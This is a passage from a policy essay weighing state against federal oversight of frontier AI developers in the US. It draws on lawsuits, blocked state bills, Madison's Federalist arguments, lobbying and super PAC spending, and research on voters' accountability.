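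So far, the Commerce Department has made no decision that could be challenged. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that at the end of September the department still hadn't told states how they could use BEAD money for anything except construction. Six senators, including Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, pressed for an answer. New Hampshire alone was waiting to use nearly $200 million.

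Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) reports that the forthcoming guidance will have to name the states that lose money over AI laws. Until then, legislators voting on an AI bill won't know whether it will cost their state money. Bullock thinks the threat of losing funds is the part of the order most likely to influence them, especially in smaller conservative states. California and New York can more easily give up the money.

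### The suits against Colorado's AI Act

The administration's first court case concerned Colorado's AI Act of 2024, a law about discrimination, not frontier safety. The act covered AI used in decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending. It required developers and the businesses that used their systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination".

Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law on April 9, 2026. It made a free speech claim and argued that the law burdened interstate commerce by applying to any AI system that affected even one Colorado resident, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026).

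The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later but left out the commerce argument, although Trump's order had put it first. Instead, the Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional racial and sexual disparities while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. Even a complete victory on that ground would leave almost entirely open whether a state can require safety plans or incident reports.

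The court never ruled on the act. On April 27 a judge approved an agreement in which the state attorney general promised xAI not to enforce the act until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request to block it (McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026)). On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. The replacement drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments (Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026)). People still get notice when AI influences an important decision about them, and can ask for a human to review an unfavorable one.

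The agreement also covers the new law. Colorado adopted its final regulations in November, which gave xAI 28 days to ask the court to block the law. The law takes effect on January 1, but the attorney general can't enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). xAI has therefore delayed enforcement without winning on the merits.

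It's hard to say how much of the rewrite was due to Washington. Colorado legislators had already postponed the original law once, and Polis, a Democrat, had supported the federal moratorium. The lawsuit probably made it harder to defend a law that was already in trouble.

xAI has also sued over two other state laws. Federal courts refused to block a California law on disclosing training data and a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people. The company appealed both decisions. Its case against Minnesota rests on free speech, not preemption, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026).

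The California appeal could matter more for frontier oversight, since SB 53 also compels companies to publish information. Preemption would move such requirements to Washington, but a broad ruling that they violate the First Amendment could prevent both the states and Congress from imposing them.

### Utah's HB 286

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee, proposed a frontier AI law for Utah in 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a bill much like SB 53, with the same computing threshold and 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. The bill would also have required child protection plans for popular chatbots.

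A House committee approved the bill without dissent. On February 12 the White House wrote to the state senate's Republican majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the senate.

The letter had no legal force, and senators could have passed the bill anyway. They may have had other reasons not to, but a letter from a president of their own party surely made passing it harder. The letter also left nothing for a court to review. If Utah had passed the bill, the administration would have needed a legal theory to challenge it, and the available ones were weak.

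Pressure of this kind works much less well on Democrats. Illinois enacted its frontier law five months later, and in June ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. Party loyalty also has limits among Republicans. On June 23 Fiefia won the Republican primary for a state senate seat against a sitting senator, with 69.5% of the vote. Voters may have chosen him for reasons unrelated to AI, but opposing the White House on it evidently didn't prevent him from winning.

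### The argument over authorization

The administration has a democratic argument as well as an economic one, because one state's rules can affect people who have no vote there. In a letter quoted by S&P Global, Representatives Evans and Langworthy wrote that the RAISE Act makes New York a "de facto national regulator". Trump made the same point about needing approval from fifty states when he signed the order, saying "All you need is one hostile actor" (Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026)). On this view, a nationally elected president has a better claim to set AI policy than one state's legislature, and waiting for Congress lets the strictest state decide for everyone.

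This is a good argument for a federal statute, which Trump also asks Congress to pass in his order. It doesn't justify every way of restraining states without one. Suing a state is easy to justify, since a judge decides whether the state broke existing law. The Utah letter was heavy-handed but ordinary political persuasion. The broadband condition is much harder to justify. Senators had considered using broadband money to discourage state AI laws, but they removed that provision along with the moratorium. Five months later, the president told officials to attempt something similar under a statute that contains nothing about AI.

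States can oppose preemption and still support federal oversight. Twenty-six attorneys general from both parties asked Congress in September for mandatory safety testing and for incident reports with public findings, while leaving state laws in place, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). The next Congress may be more receptive, since Democrats take control in January. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the leading House bill is being rewritten to let stricter state rules survive.

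## Does dividing oversight among states spread power or concentrate it?

The Trump administration hasn't stopped the states from regulating frontier developers, so the federal government and several states still share power over them. Supporters of state oversight fear that a president could decide alone which models the country gets. Opponents fear that a few large states will write the rules for everyone else. Both sides can quote James Madison, who helped write the Constitution and contributed in 1787 and 1788 to *The Federalist*, a series of essays urging New Yorkers to ratify it.

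### Madison's double security

Madison thought elections were the main control on a government, but he wanted other safeguards too. In *The Federalist 51* he explains that the Constitution divides power between the federal government and the states, and then among separate branches within each government. He calls the result a "double security" and predicts that "the different governments will controul each other". He expected officials to resist anyone who tried to take over because they would have their own offices and ambitions to protect, not because they would be especially virtuous.

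Dividing oversight spreads power only if officials don't depend on the people they are supposed to check. Federal oversight of frontier AI does badly by this standard because the president can fire the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary, the NSA director and the White House's advisers. They may disagree in private, but the president can settle the matter. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, answers to his state's voters. President Trump could criticize Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI, or have the Justice Department argue against it, but he couldn't order Bonta to drop it.

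That independence would matter most if a president wanted to reward or punish a developer. The export controls of June 2026 took two Anthropic models off the market within hours, and in the Pentagon dispute a judge found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company. Other companies surely noticed. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work one day after the government moved against Anthropic.

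Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, uses China to show where this kind of leverage could lead. China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for public AI services in 2023. Over time, regulators came to withhold approval until a model satisfied them on ideology as well as safety. Loesel expects an American gatekeeper to be tempted to do something similar. One administration might ask for proof that a model won't help build cyberweapons, and a later one might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. American courts would be a much bigger obstacle to this than Chinese ones, but only if a company was willing to sue the officials who controlled its next release.

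State oversight would help with only part of this problem, because states can restrict a developer that federal officials have left alone but can't lift a federal restriction. If federal officials ignored a danger in the model of a company the president liked, a state attorney general could still investigate and sue. But if they forced a rival's model off the market, no state could put it back. Nor could a state make them give one political party the early access they had given the other.

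California has tried to soften one kind of federal punishment. The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on March 30, requires the state's chief information security officer to review any new federal designation of a company as a supply chain risk. If the officer finds the designation improper, state agencies get guidance on how to keep buying from the company. Newsday links the order to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but the order covers only new designations, so it came too late for Anthropic's. A punished company would keep California as a large customer but still lose its defense work.

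The same order shows that a governor can also accumulate power. It asked state departments to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts, covering matters such as harmful bias and civil liberties. *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up*, a Bloomberg Government commentary, argues that AI vendors can't give up this market and so must follow California's rules, with "no legislation needed". The order only requested recommendations, so this overstates its effect. Still, a governor who can set conditions on a huge market without a vote could also use them to favor or punish companies.

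### Party loyalty

Madison expected officials to defend their own institutions. Bulman-Pozen (2014), in *Partisan Federalism*, thinks party competition explains more of their behavior. She argues that states oppose federal policy because they are run by a different party from the one in power nationally, "not because they are states as such". For example, when Republican officials in 27 states sued over President Obama's health care law, no Democratic state officials joined them.

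Frontier AI fits this account fairly well. Democrats run all three states that have frontier laws, and the president is a Republican. Republican legislators elsewhere proposed similar laws but often gave way to the White House. In Tennessee, Senator Ken Yager told a committee in April that he had amended his bill "at the suggestion of the White House" after a phone call that morning, Axios reported. The original bill had resembled California's and New York's laws, but the amended version covered only chatbots. A Republican bill in Nebraska shrank in the same way. In Florida, a bill backed by Governor Ron DeSantis passed the state senate, but the House speaker refused to take it up and said he shared the White House's view, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026).

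Utah's bill failed even though some Republicans objected to the pressure. Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) reports that more than 50 state legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease it. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, argued that states should lead on AI policy (KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026)).

California may also be less eager to oversee AI when a Democrat is president. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, under Biden, and signed SB 53 in 2025, under Trump. This is weak evidence, because SB 53 was also a much milder bill.

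Bulman-Pozen's theory is somewhat reassuring because the party out of power in Washington always controls some states. After a change of president, the opposition might come from Utah or Tennessee, where Republicans have already drafted frontier bills. The greater danger would be if the leaders of both parties agreed to regulate developers lightly. No state would then have a partisan reason to object, even if oversight were divided among many of them.

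### Three states and everyone else

One argument against state oversight is that most Americans can't vote for the legislators who wrote the three frontier laws or the attorneys general who enforce them. In July 2025, California had 39,355,309 residents, New York 20,002,427 and Illinois 12,719,141, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026). Together, the three states had about 72.1 million of the country's 341.8 million people, or 21.1%. The other 270 million or so lived elsewhere.

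State laws also affect people in other states. Gerken and Dawson, in *Living Under Someone Else's Law*, call such effects "spillovers". Carmakers build cleaner cars for the whole country to keep their Californian customers, and school boards elsewhere end up with textbooks written to suit Texas. Rules for frontier models spill over even more easily than rules for cars, because a developer trains a model once and serves it everywhere, so the safety framework that California requires covers the same model that people use in Ohio.

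Larger states have more leverage over developers. A developer that found Wyoming's rules intolerable could stop serving the state and lose less than 0.2% of the American population, while leaving California would mean losing 11.5%. State officials know their laws have national effects, and some welcome it. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a push for a state-led national framework in place of federal rules.

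The best argument against dividing oversight among states comes from Madison. *The Federalist 10* defines a faction as a group whose shared passion or interest goes against other citizens' rights or the good of the community. Madison argues that a small society contains few interests, so one of them can easily become a majority and oppress the rest. If you "extend the sphere", a would-be majority has to win over many more kinds of people. A safety scare or a dominant local industry could sway one state's legislature, but Congress also answers to farmers in Iowa and nurses in Georgia. Madison wanted the national legislature to handle "great and aggregate interests", and AI seems to be one because people use it in every state.

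Madison thought the federal system would limit the damage from a bad state government. Its leaders might "kindle a flame within their particular States", but the fire wouldn't spread to the others. That protection is much weaker if a state's rules affect a product nationwide. The emergency shutdown power proposed for California, for example, could take a model away from about 302 million Americans who live in other states.

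But Madison's argument favors Congress much more than it favors a president. A large republic protects people because representatives of many different interests have to agree before anything happens. A cabinet secretary can sign an export-control letter without that agreement. California's legislature represents about ten times as many people as the 1790 census counted in the whole United States. So *The Federalist 10* gives a reason to prefer a federal AI statute to SB 53, but little reason to prefer an executive order.

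Gerken and Dawson accept that spillovers cause problems but think they also benefit democracy. If no state has acted, opponents of regulation can win by blocking bills in Congress. Once a large state's rule affects the whole market, those opponents have a reason to negotiate. In 2010 California banned the sale of eggs from hens in cramped cages, wherever the hens lived. By 2012 Congress was considering a bill to apply California's standard nationally, and big producers had compromised with animal-rights groups.

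Something similar may be happening with AI. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state laws without offering any safety rules in exchange. The House draft of June 2026, which followed California's and New York's laws, would also block state laws but offered safety rules in return. But the egg bill didn't pass, and Congress hasn't passed a frontier AI law either. Until it does, state laws will keep affecting people in other states.

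People can still take part in another state's politics to some extent. Bulman-Pozen argues that people can feel represented by a state where they don't live, and often give money to its candidates. In Wisconsin's 2012 recall election for governor, both main candidates received contributions from all fifty states. An Ohioan who wants stricter AI rules might see California's legislature as acting on her behalf. But this is a poor substitute for a vote, especially for an Ohioan who wants looser rules. An Ohioan may not even have a right to see another state's records, because the Supreme Court ruled in *McBurney v. Young* (2013) that states can refuse records requests from nonresidents.

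Federal control would give a say to all American voters but to almost no one abroad. About 96% of the world's population lives outside the United States, and very few of those people can vote in any American election. Lutnick's order in June cut off foreign users as well as Americans, and the foreign users had no representative in Congress to complain to.

### How much safer are several overseers?

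*State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) argues that oversight by many jurisdictions is more resilient than a uniform system. The arithmetic below uses invented probabilities to show when that would be true.

Suppose four overseers examine a model with a dangerous flaw. Each has a 30% chance of missing it, and the developer fixes the flaw if even one overseer notices it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, or less than 1%.

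Now suppose that one time in ten, a shared cause makes all four miss the flaw. Perhaps they all rely on the same company report, and the company left the flaw out. The other nine times, they make independent mistakes as before. The chance that all four miss the flaw is now 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.0081), or about 0.11, which is about 13 times what it was before.

| Number of overseers | All miss it, independent mistakes | All miss it, shared cause one time in ten |
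|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 37% |
| 2 | 9% | 18% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 10% |

Almost all of the 11% comes from the shared cause, so going from four overseers to ten barely helps, and no number of overseers can bring the figure below 10%. If the shared cause occurred one time in twenty instead, four overseers would all miss the flaw about 6% of the time. Giving existing overseers different sources of evidence is therefore more useful than adding new ones who read the same reports.

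Having more overseers also creates more chances to pass a bad rule. Suppose each of the 50 states has an independent 5% chance of passing a harmful rule that binds the whole national market. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, which opponents of state regulation can reasonably find alarming.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that any state can bind the whole market. If only the ten largest could, the chance of a harmful rule would fall to 40%, and if only three could, to 14%. The calculation also assumes that states decide independently, but in practice they borrow from each other, as New York and Illinois did from California. If all 50 copied one bill, the chance would return to 5%. Copying makes a harmful rule less likely, but it also makes the states worse at catching each other's mistakes.

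The 92% is also calculated as if every harmful rule were equally bad and permanent. But a legislature can repeal a harmful rule, a court can strike it down, and Congress can override it. These remedies take time, so they help much more with a badly designed reporting form than with a wrongful shutdown order.

### What the overseers share

In practice, state overseers' information is far from independent, because all three states depend on reports from the same companies, under much the same definitions. If a developer doesn't notice an incident, or decides it falls below the threshold, all three states may not learn of it. The Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53's reporting rules, and it might well have fallen outside the other two laws' rules too.

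Starting in 2028, Illinois will get some separate evidence from outside auditors, who must send full reports to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, according to National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. But a compliance audit could miss a danger that isn't in the company's framework.

Federal testers have a better chance of finding such a danger because they can examine the model itself. A fourth state with a copy of SB 53 would probably add less than CAISI does, even though CAISI needs the developer's consent. But federal overseers all answer to the president. If a president wanted to protect a company from an embarrassing test result, CAISI, the NSA and the Treasury could all ignore it. In the arithmetic above, that would be a shared cause, just like a misleading company report.

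*How preemption worsens the AI accountability gap*, a commentary in Route Fifty, warns that overriding state laws before there are strong federal ones would shift power to "a few federal chokepoints" and a handful of dominant companies. That seems right while federal oversight depends on executive discretion, because preemption would remove state overseers, whom the president can't direct. The risk would be smaller under a federal statute that gave judges and Congress a real part in decisions.

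State and federal overseers could make up for each other's weaknesses if they shared what they knew. A state attorney general could act on a federal test result that the president preferred to ignore, and federal testers could tell states about incidents that a company hadn't reported. California can already pass incident reports to the federal government, but the federal government shares much less in return. The best evidence therefore stays with officials who answer to the president, and state officials, whom he can't fire, mostly have to rely on what companies tell them.

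## Which level is easier for AI companies to sway?

State officials mostly rely on what developers tell them, which gives developers some influence even without political spending. Companies can also lobby, fund election campaigns, threaten to move away, and hire former officials. There are good reasons to expect most of this to work better on a state than on the federal government. The record on frontier AI is less clear, since developers have softened state laws without stopping them, and Congress has passed no frontier AI law to compare.

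### Why states look like easier targets

Legislators who are short of time and staff need help writing bills, and companies are willing to provide it. The National Conference of State Legislatures classifies only ten states as having full-time or nearly full-time legislatures. Most legislators elsewhere have another job, and Utah's meet for 45 days a year. In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez studied the American Legislative Exchange Council, through which companies and conservative legislators write bills for states to copy. He found that legislators were more likely to use its bills when they lacked the time and resources to write their own.

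State legislators commonly copy bills from model legislation written by outside groups. In 2019 USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity reported that legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model legislation in eight years, and that more than 2,100 became law. Some of the models came from advocacy groups rather than companies.

This research is less worrying for frontier AI than it first appears, because California, New York and Illinois are among the ten states with full-time legislatures. It would be more worrying if smaller states began writing their own frontier AI laws.

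The threat to leave also works better on a state, because a developer could move its headquarters to Texas far more easily than it could leave the United States. In 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed, might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if officials blocked the company's restructuring, though OpenAI said it had no such plans. When Attorney General Rob Bonta accepted the restructuring a month later, he listed a commitment to stay in California among the concessions he had won.

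California could lose a lot of tax revenue if AI companies left. Rising AI share prices were adding about $11 billion to its tax collections in late 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Budget Weak, Despite $11B AI Boom* (2025), and the richest 1% of residents pay nearly half of its personal income tax. The threat to leave sways politicians who worry about jobs and taxes, even though moving wouldn't free a developer from state rules. New York's law, for example, covers any frontier model that operates even partly in the state, wherever the company has its offices. In Washington, the equivalent argument is that strict rules would let China take the lead in AI.

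Jobs after office probably give companies more influence in Washington than in state capitals, because personal contacts in Washington are worth more. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. Federal testers also have skills that developers want. Elizabeth Kelly, who ran CAISI's predecessor under President Biden, joined Anthropic in 2025. Such moves needn't involve favoritism, but an official who may want a similar job later has a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

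Past employment is a poor guide to how a politician will vote, though. New York assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the state's RAISE Act, used to work at Palantir, a data analysis company. So did Scott Sakakihara, a newly elected California state senator. He received most of the $2.6 million that one Meta-funded committee spent on state legislative campaigns, according to CalMatters' *After Silicon Valley spending spree, more moderate Democrats are heading to the Capitol* (2026).

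### How the RAISE Act got weaker

New York's RAISE Act is the best-documented case of companies pressing a state over frontier AI. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) recounts how industry groups lobbied against the bill in the legislature and lost. After it passed in June 2025, they turned to Governor Kathy Hochul. A New York governor can wait until the end of the year to sign a bill, and can refuse to sign unless its sponsors agree to changes in private negotiations.

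In December Hochul proposed replacing the RAISE Act's entire text with that of California's SB 53, almost word for word (Lapowsky, *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*). The sponsors won some concessions over the next ten days. Her first version gave companies 15 days to report an incident and capped every fine at $1 million, according to Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect. The final version kept the original 72-hour deadline and allowed fines of $3 million for repeat violations.

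Most of the other losses were permanent. The table compares the bill the legislature passed in June, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with the replacement Hochul signed in March, *An act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026).

| Subject | June 2025 text | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if a model would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
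| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model | Covered if the computing cost over $5 million | No separate rule |
| Theft of model weights | Report it if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Report it if someone dies or is injured |
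| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Published summaries of risk assessments |
| What the attorney general can seek | Up to $10 million, then $30 million, plus court orders | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

"Critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The change to incident reports may matter most. Under the June text, a company whose model weights had been stolen would have had to tell the state while there was still time to act. The company would also have had to report a model doing something no user had requested, if that behavior showed an increased risk of critical harm. The June text might well have covered the Hugging Face attack, but the final version probably wouldn't have.

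The rewrite was stronger in some ways. It lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to more than 50, required regular reports on the risks of internal use, and created the oversight office, which can charge developers for its costs. The office's rules might restore some of the dropped reporting requirements, but they couldn't restore the ban on releasing dangerous models.

Andrew Gounardes, the bill's sponsor in the state senate, told the San Francisco Public Press that he "felt a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations. The American Innovators Network, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs, spent more than $100,000 on digital ads and sent New Yorkers text messages attacking the bill. Dayen reports that Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill, and Tech:NYC, a trade group that wanted it to be more like California's law, both held fundraisers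 for Hochul.

None of this proves that donations changed Hochul's mind. Supporters of the bill also held a fundraiser, which raised about $250,000, and her spokesperson said that donations have no effect on her decisions. Hochul's explanation, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That might justify a clearer definition of an incident, but it doesn't explain cutting the fines by 90%. According to Lapowsky's sources, Hochul's first draft went further than Tech:NYC had asked, and the trade group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. The most likely explanation is a mixture of industry pressure and a wish to match California's law, which companies had already accepted.

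New York's legislators had resisted the same lobbyists for months. The governor was easier to persuade, perhaps because the industry had to win over only one person. Companies also won late concessions on California's SB 53, but it is harder to tell who asked for what there because the state's open records law exempts legislators' correspondence. Legislative officials refused to release any of it to the San Francisco Public Press.

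### Lobbying totals

Frontier developers spend much more lobbying in Washington than in Sacramento. The federal figures below come from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The California figures come from CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026).

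| Company | Washington, July to September 2026 | California, all of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million | $4.6 million |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | over $200,000 |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | over $155,000 |

Anthropic spent about ten times as much on lobbying in Washington in three months as it had in California in a year. The gap is partly because the California spending came earlier, and AI companies' lobbying has grown quickly. The companies also have more to discuss with the federal government. Rules for releasing new models have been one of the main subjects since the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

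Congress is also bigger than California's legislature. If Meta kept up its federal spending pace for a year, it would spend about $44,000 for each of the 535 members. Its California spending came to about $38,000 for each of the state's 120 legislators, who have fewer staff than members of Congress to check what Meta's lobbyists say.

Lobbying reports omit some of the ways companies win goodwill. In 2025 Meta gave $1,245,000 to nonprofits at the request of California officials, including Newsom and legislators from both parties. Newsom's spokesperson told CalMatters that such payments don't influence decisions. In Washington, Meta gave $5 million toward President Trump's White House ballroom, and Google and Nvidia also contributed (The Daily Beast, *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*). California requires officials to disclose the larger payments they request, whereas the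 public learned the size of Meta's ballroom gift from the press.

### The 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI in the 2026 congressional races. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of federal rules that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

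The most expensive fight was over Bores, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, hoping to deter other politicians from regulating AI. Groups that favor AI safety spent more than $19 million supporting him. In June he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, 39% to 35%.

It's hard to say how much the attacks contributed to Bores's defeat. Lasher was always the favorite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind him. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* notes that Bores's odds on a prediction market rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% the day before the vote, so the attacks may have helped him by making him famous. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety and disowned both networks in his victory speech.

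According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed in November won, with two races still undecided, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a House seat with Public First's help. Even successful candidates don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favor of state AI rules that its donors oppose.

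A pledge or a super PAC's budget can overstate what a company spends. The Daily Beast reports that Meta committed $65 million to state elections but took back $25 million. In California, technology companies and investors spent at least $50 million on state races, and at least nine Democrats with business backing won seats in the legislature. Not all of that spending was about AI, since much of the money came from cryptocurrency investors and some from Airbnb.

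State elections can be expensive to influence. Outside groups spent $9.2 million on one California Assembly primary, more than the campaign against Bores cost, to attack the labor leader Ada Briceño and promote a rival. Meta and Google were among the largest contributors. Briceño had been ahead in her own polling when the spending began, but she lost. A California Assembly district has about 490,000 residents, far fewer than a congressional district, and the winner gets one vote out of 80 instead of one out of 435. By that measure, the money bought more influence in Sacramento than it could have in Washington. Such spending doesn't always work in state races either. A political scientist told CalMatters that in another Assembly race it had made the candidate it opposed better known.

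The industry's critics were also better funded in the congressional races. Public First outspent Leading the Future, while TechEquity Action, a group that favors regulation, had $1 million for its campaign against tech money across all of California. But Public First isn't independent of AI companies, so candidates who wanted help against one group of AI donors often got it from another. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and the company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

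### Why companies want one federal rule

Many developers and investors have lobbied for a federal law that overrides state ones. This is only weak evidence that they expect Washington to be more lenient, because a company would rather write one incident report than several, even if the single federal rule were strict. Anthropic's draft federal bill, for example, would combine preemption of state laws with a way to block dangerous models.

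Support for the proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws is better evidence that at least some companies wanted less regulation as well as more uniform regulation, since the moratorium came with no federal safety rules. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass it. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed it.

The moratorium's failure shows that AI companies cannot always get what they want from Congress. They can block a bill there much more easily than they can pass one, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. This lets 41 senators block a frontier safety law, or a law that overrides the states. In California, where Democrats hold large majorities in both chambers, a company that wants to kill a safety bill usually has to win over many Democratic legislators or persuade the governor to veto it.

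## Are voters better able to hold state or federal overseers to account?

Pressure from companies does less damage if voters notice when officials give in and can vote them out. Supporters of state oversight often argue that voters can do this more easily at the state level because state governments are closer to the people. In a Route Fifty commentary, Alan Shark, who teaches public policy at George Mason University, calls state and local institutions the "closest" layer of democratic accountability for AI. He warns that without them, people harmed by an AI system may have nobody to call except an understaffed federal agency.

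State legislators don't always represent fewer people than US House members do. An average US House district has about 786,000 people, while a New York Assembly member represents about 133,000 and a California state senator about 984,000. A smaller district also only helps voters hold their representative to account if they know what the representative is doing.

### What voters know about state legislators

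Most voters know little about their state legislators. In *Accountability in State Legislatures*, the political scientist Steven Rogers combined voter surveys with two decades of election results and concluded that state legislators have little electoral reason to act in their constituents' interest. On the Niskanen Center's podcast *Can state politicians be held accountable to the public?* (2023), he said that only about 11% of voters could name their state representative. When he asked people whether they could tell him anything their state legislator had done, 75% said no or didn't know. In Tennessee, 22% of voters picked their state legislator from a list of four names, 16 points fewer than could identify their member of Congress.

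Many voters can't vote out a bad state legislator because no one runs against the incumbent. From 2001 to 2020, about 35% of state legislators seeking reelection had no challenger in either the primary or the general election. By contrast, about 90% of US House incumbents face a challenger from the other major party.

Thin news coverage is part of the problem. The number of reporters covering state government has fallen by more than a third since 2000. In a book excerpt published in the Minnesota Reformer (2023), Rogers estimates that coverage would have to triple for voters to know as much about their state legislature as they do about Congress. California is better served than most states, since nonprofit newsrooms such as CalMatters have closely followed its frontier AI law, SB 53. But even there, very few voters could say whether their own representative supported cutting the law's maximum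 penalty.

### How national politics decides state elections

Voters who can't name their state legislator usually know which party they prefer, and they mostly base that preference on national politics. Rogers compared the seats Democrats gained or lost in state legislatures with those they gained or lost in the US House, and found a correlation of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect correlation. State legislators can therefore win or lose seats over events they had little to do with. Rogers told Route Fifty (*Are elections enough to keep state legislators in check?*, 2023) that many Democratic legislators won their seats when voters were angry about Hurricane Katrina and the economy, then lost them in the backlash against President Obama's health care law.

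Daniel Hopkins found a similar trend in elections for governor. In *The Increasingly United States* (2018), he reports that how places vote for governor and how they vote for president have become much more alike since the 1980s. He thinks the media are partly responsible, because people have moved from local newspapers and television to national cable channels and websites.

In *Laboratories against Democracy* (2022), Jacob Grumbach argues that national parties have also used their control of states to weaken democracy there. He scored each state from 2000 to 2018 on dozens of indicators, such as gerrymandering and waiting times to vote, and tested what made the scores change. Republican control lowered a state's score sharply, while close competition between the parties made little difference. The scores depend on which election rules count as undemocratic, and Republicans would dispute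 some of Grumbach's choices. Still, he shows that state officials can change the rules under which voters judge them.

Christopher Warshaw is more optimistic. *Dynamic Democracy*, his study with Devin Caughey of state policy over many decades, found that policy follows public opinion, though slowly. Policy matched what most of a state's residents wanted about 59% of the time, and that share rose by about three points a decade. Warshaw told the Niskanen Center that politicians often change course because they fear losing. For example, Virginia's Republican legislature expanded Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, after Democrats gained seats in 2017 but fell short of a majority. Warshaw also estimates that a state legislator with extreme views loses one to three percentage points in a general election, compared with three or four at most for a member of Congress. By that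 measure, voters hold state legislators to account slightly less than they do members of Congress.

The slow responsiveness Warshaw describes is less reassuring for frontier AI than for health care. Reluctant states had decades to accept Medicaid, whereas a frontier model can be out of date within a year. People also notice when they get health insurance, but few will ever notice that a developer has improved its safety framework, and the public won't see any disaster the improvement prevents.

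### Majority rule in the states and in Washington

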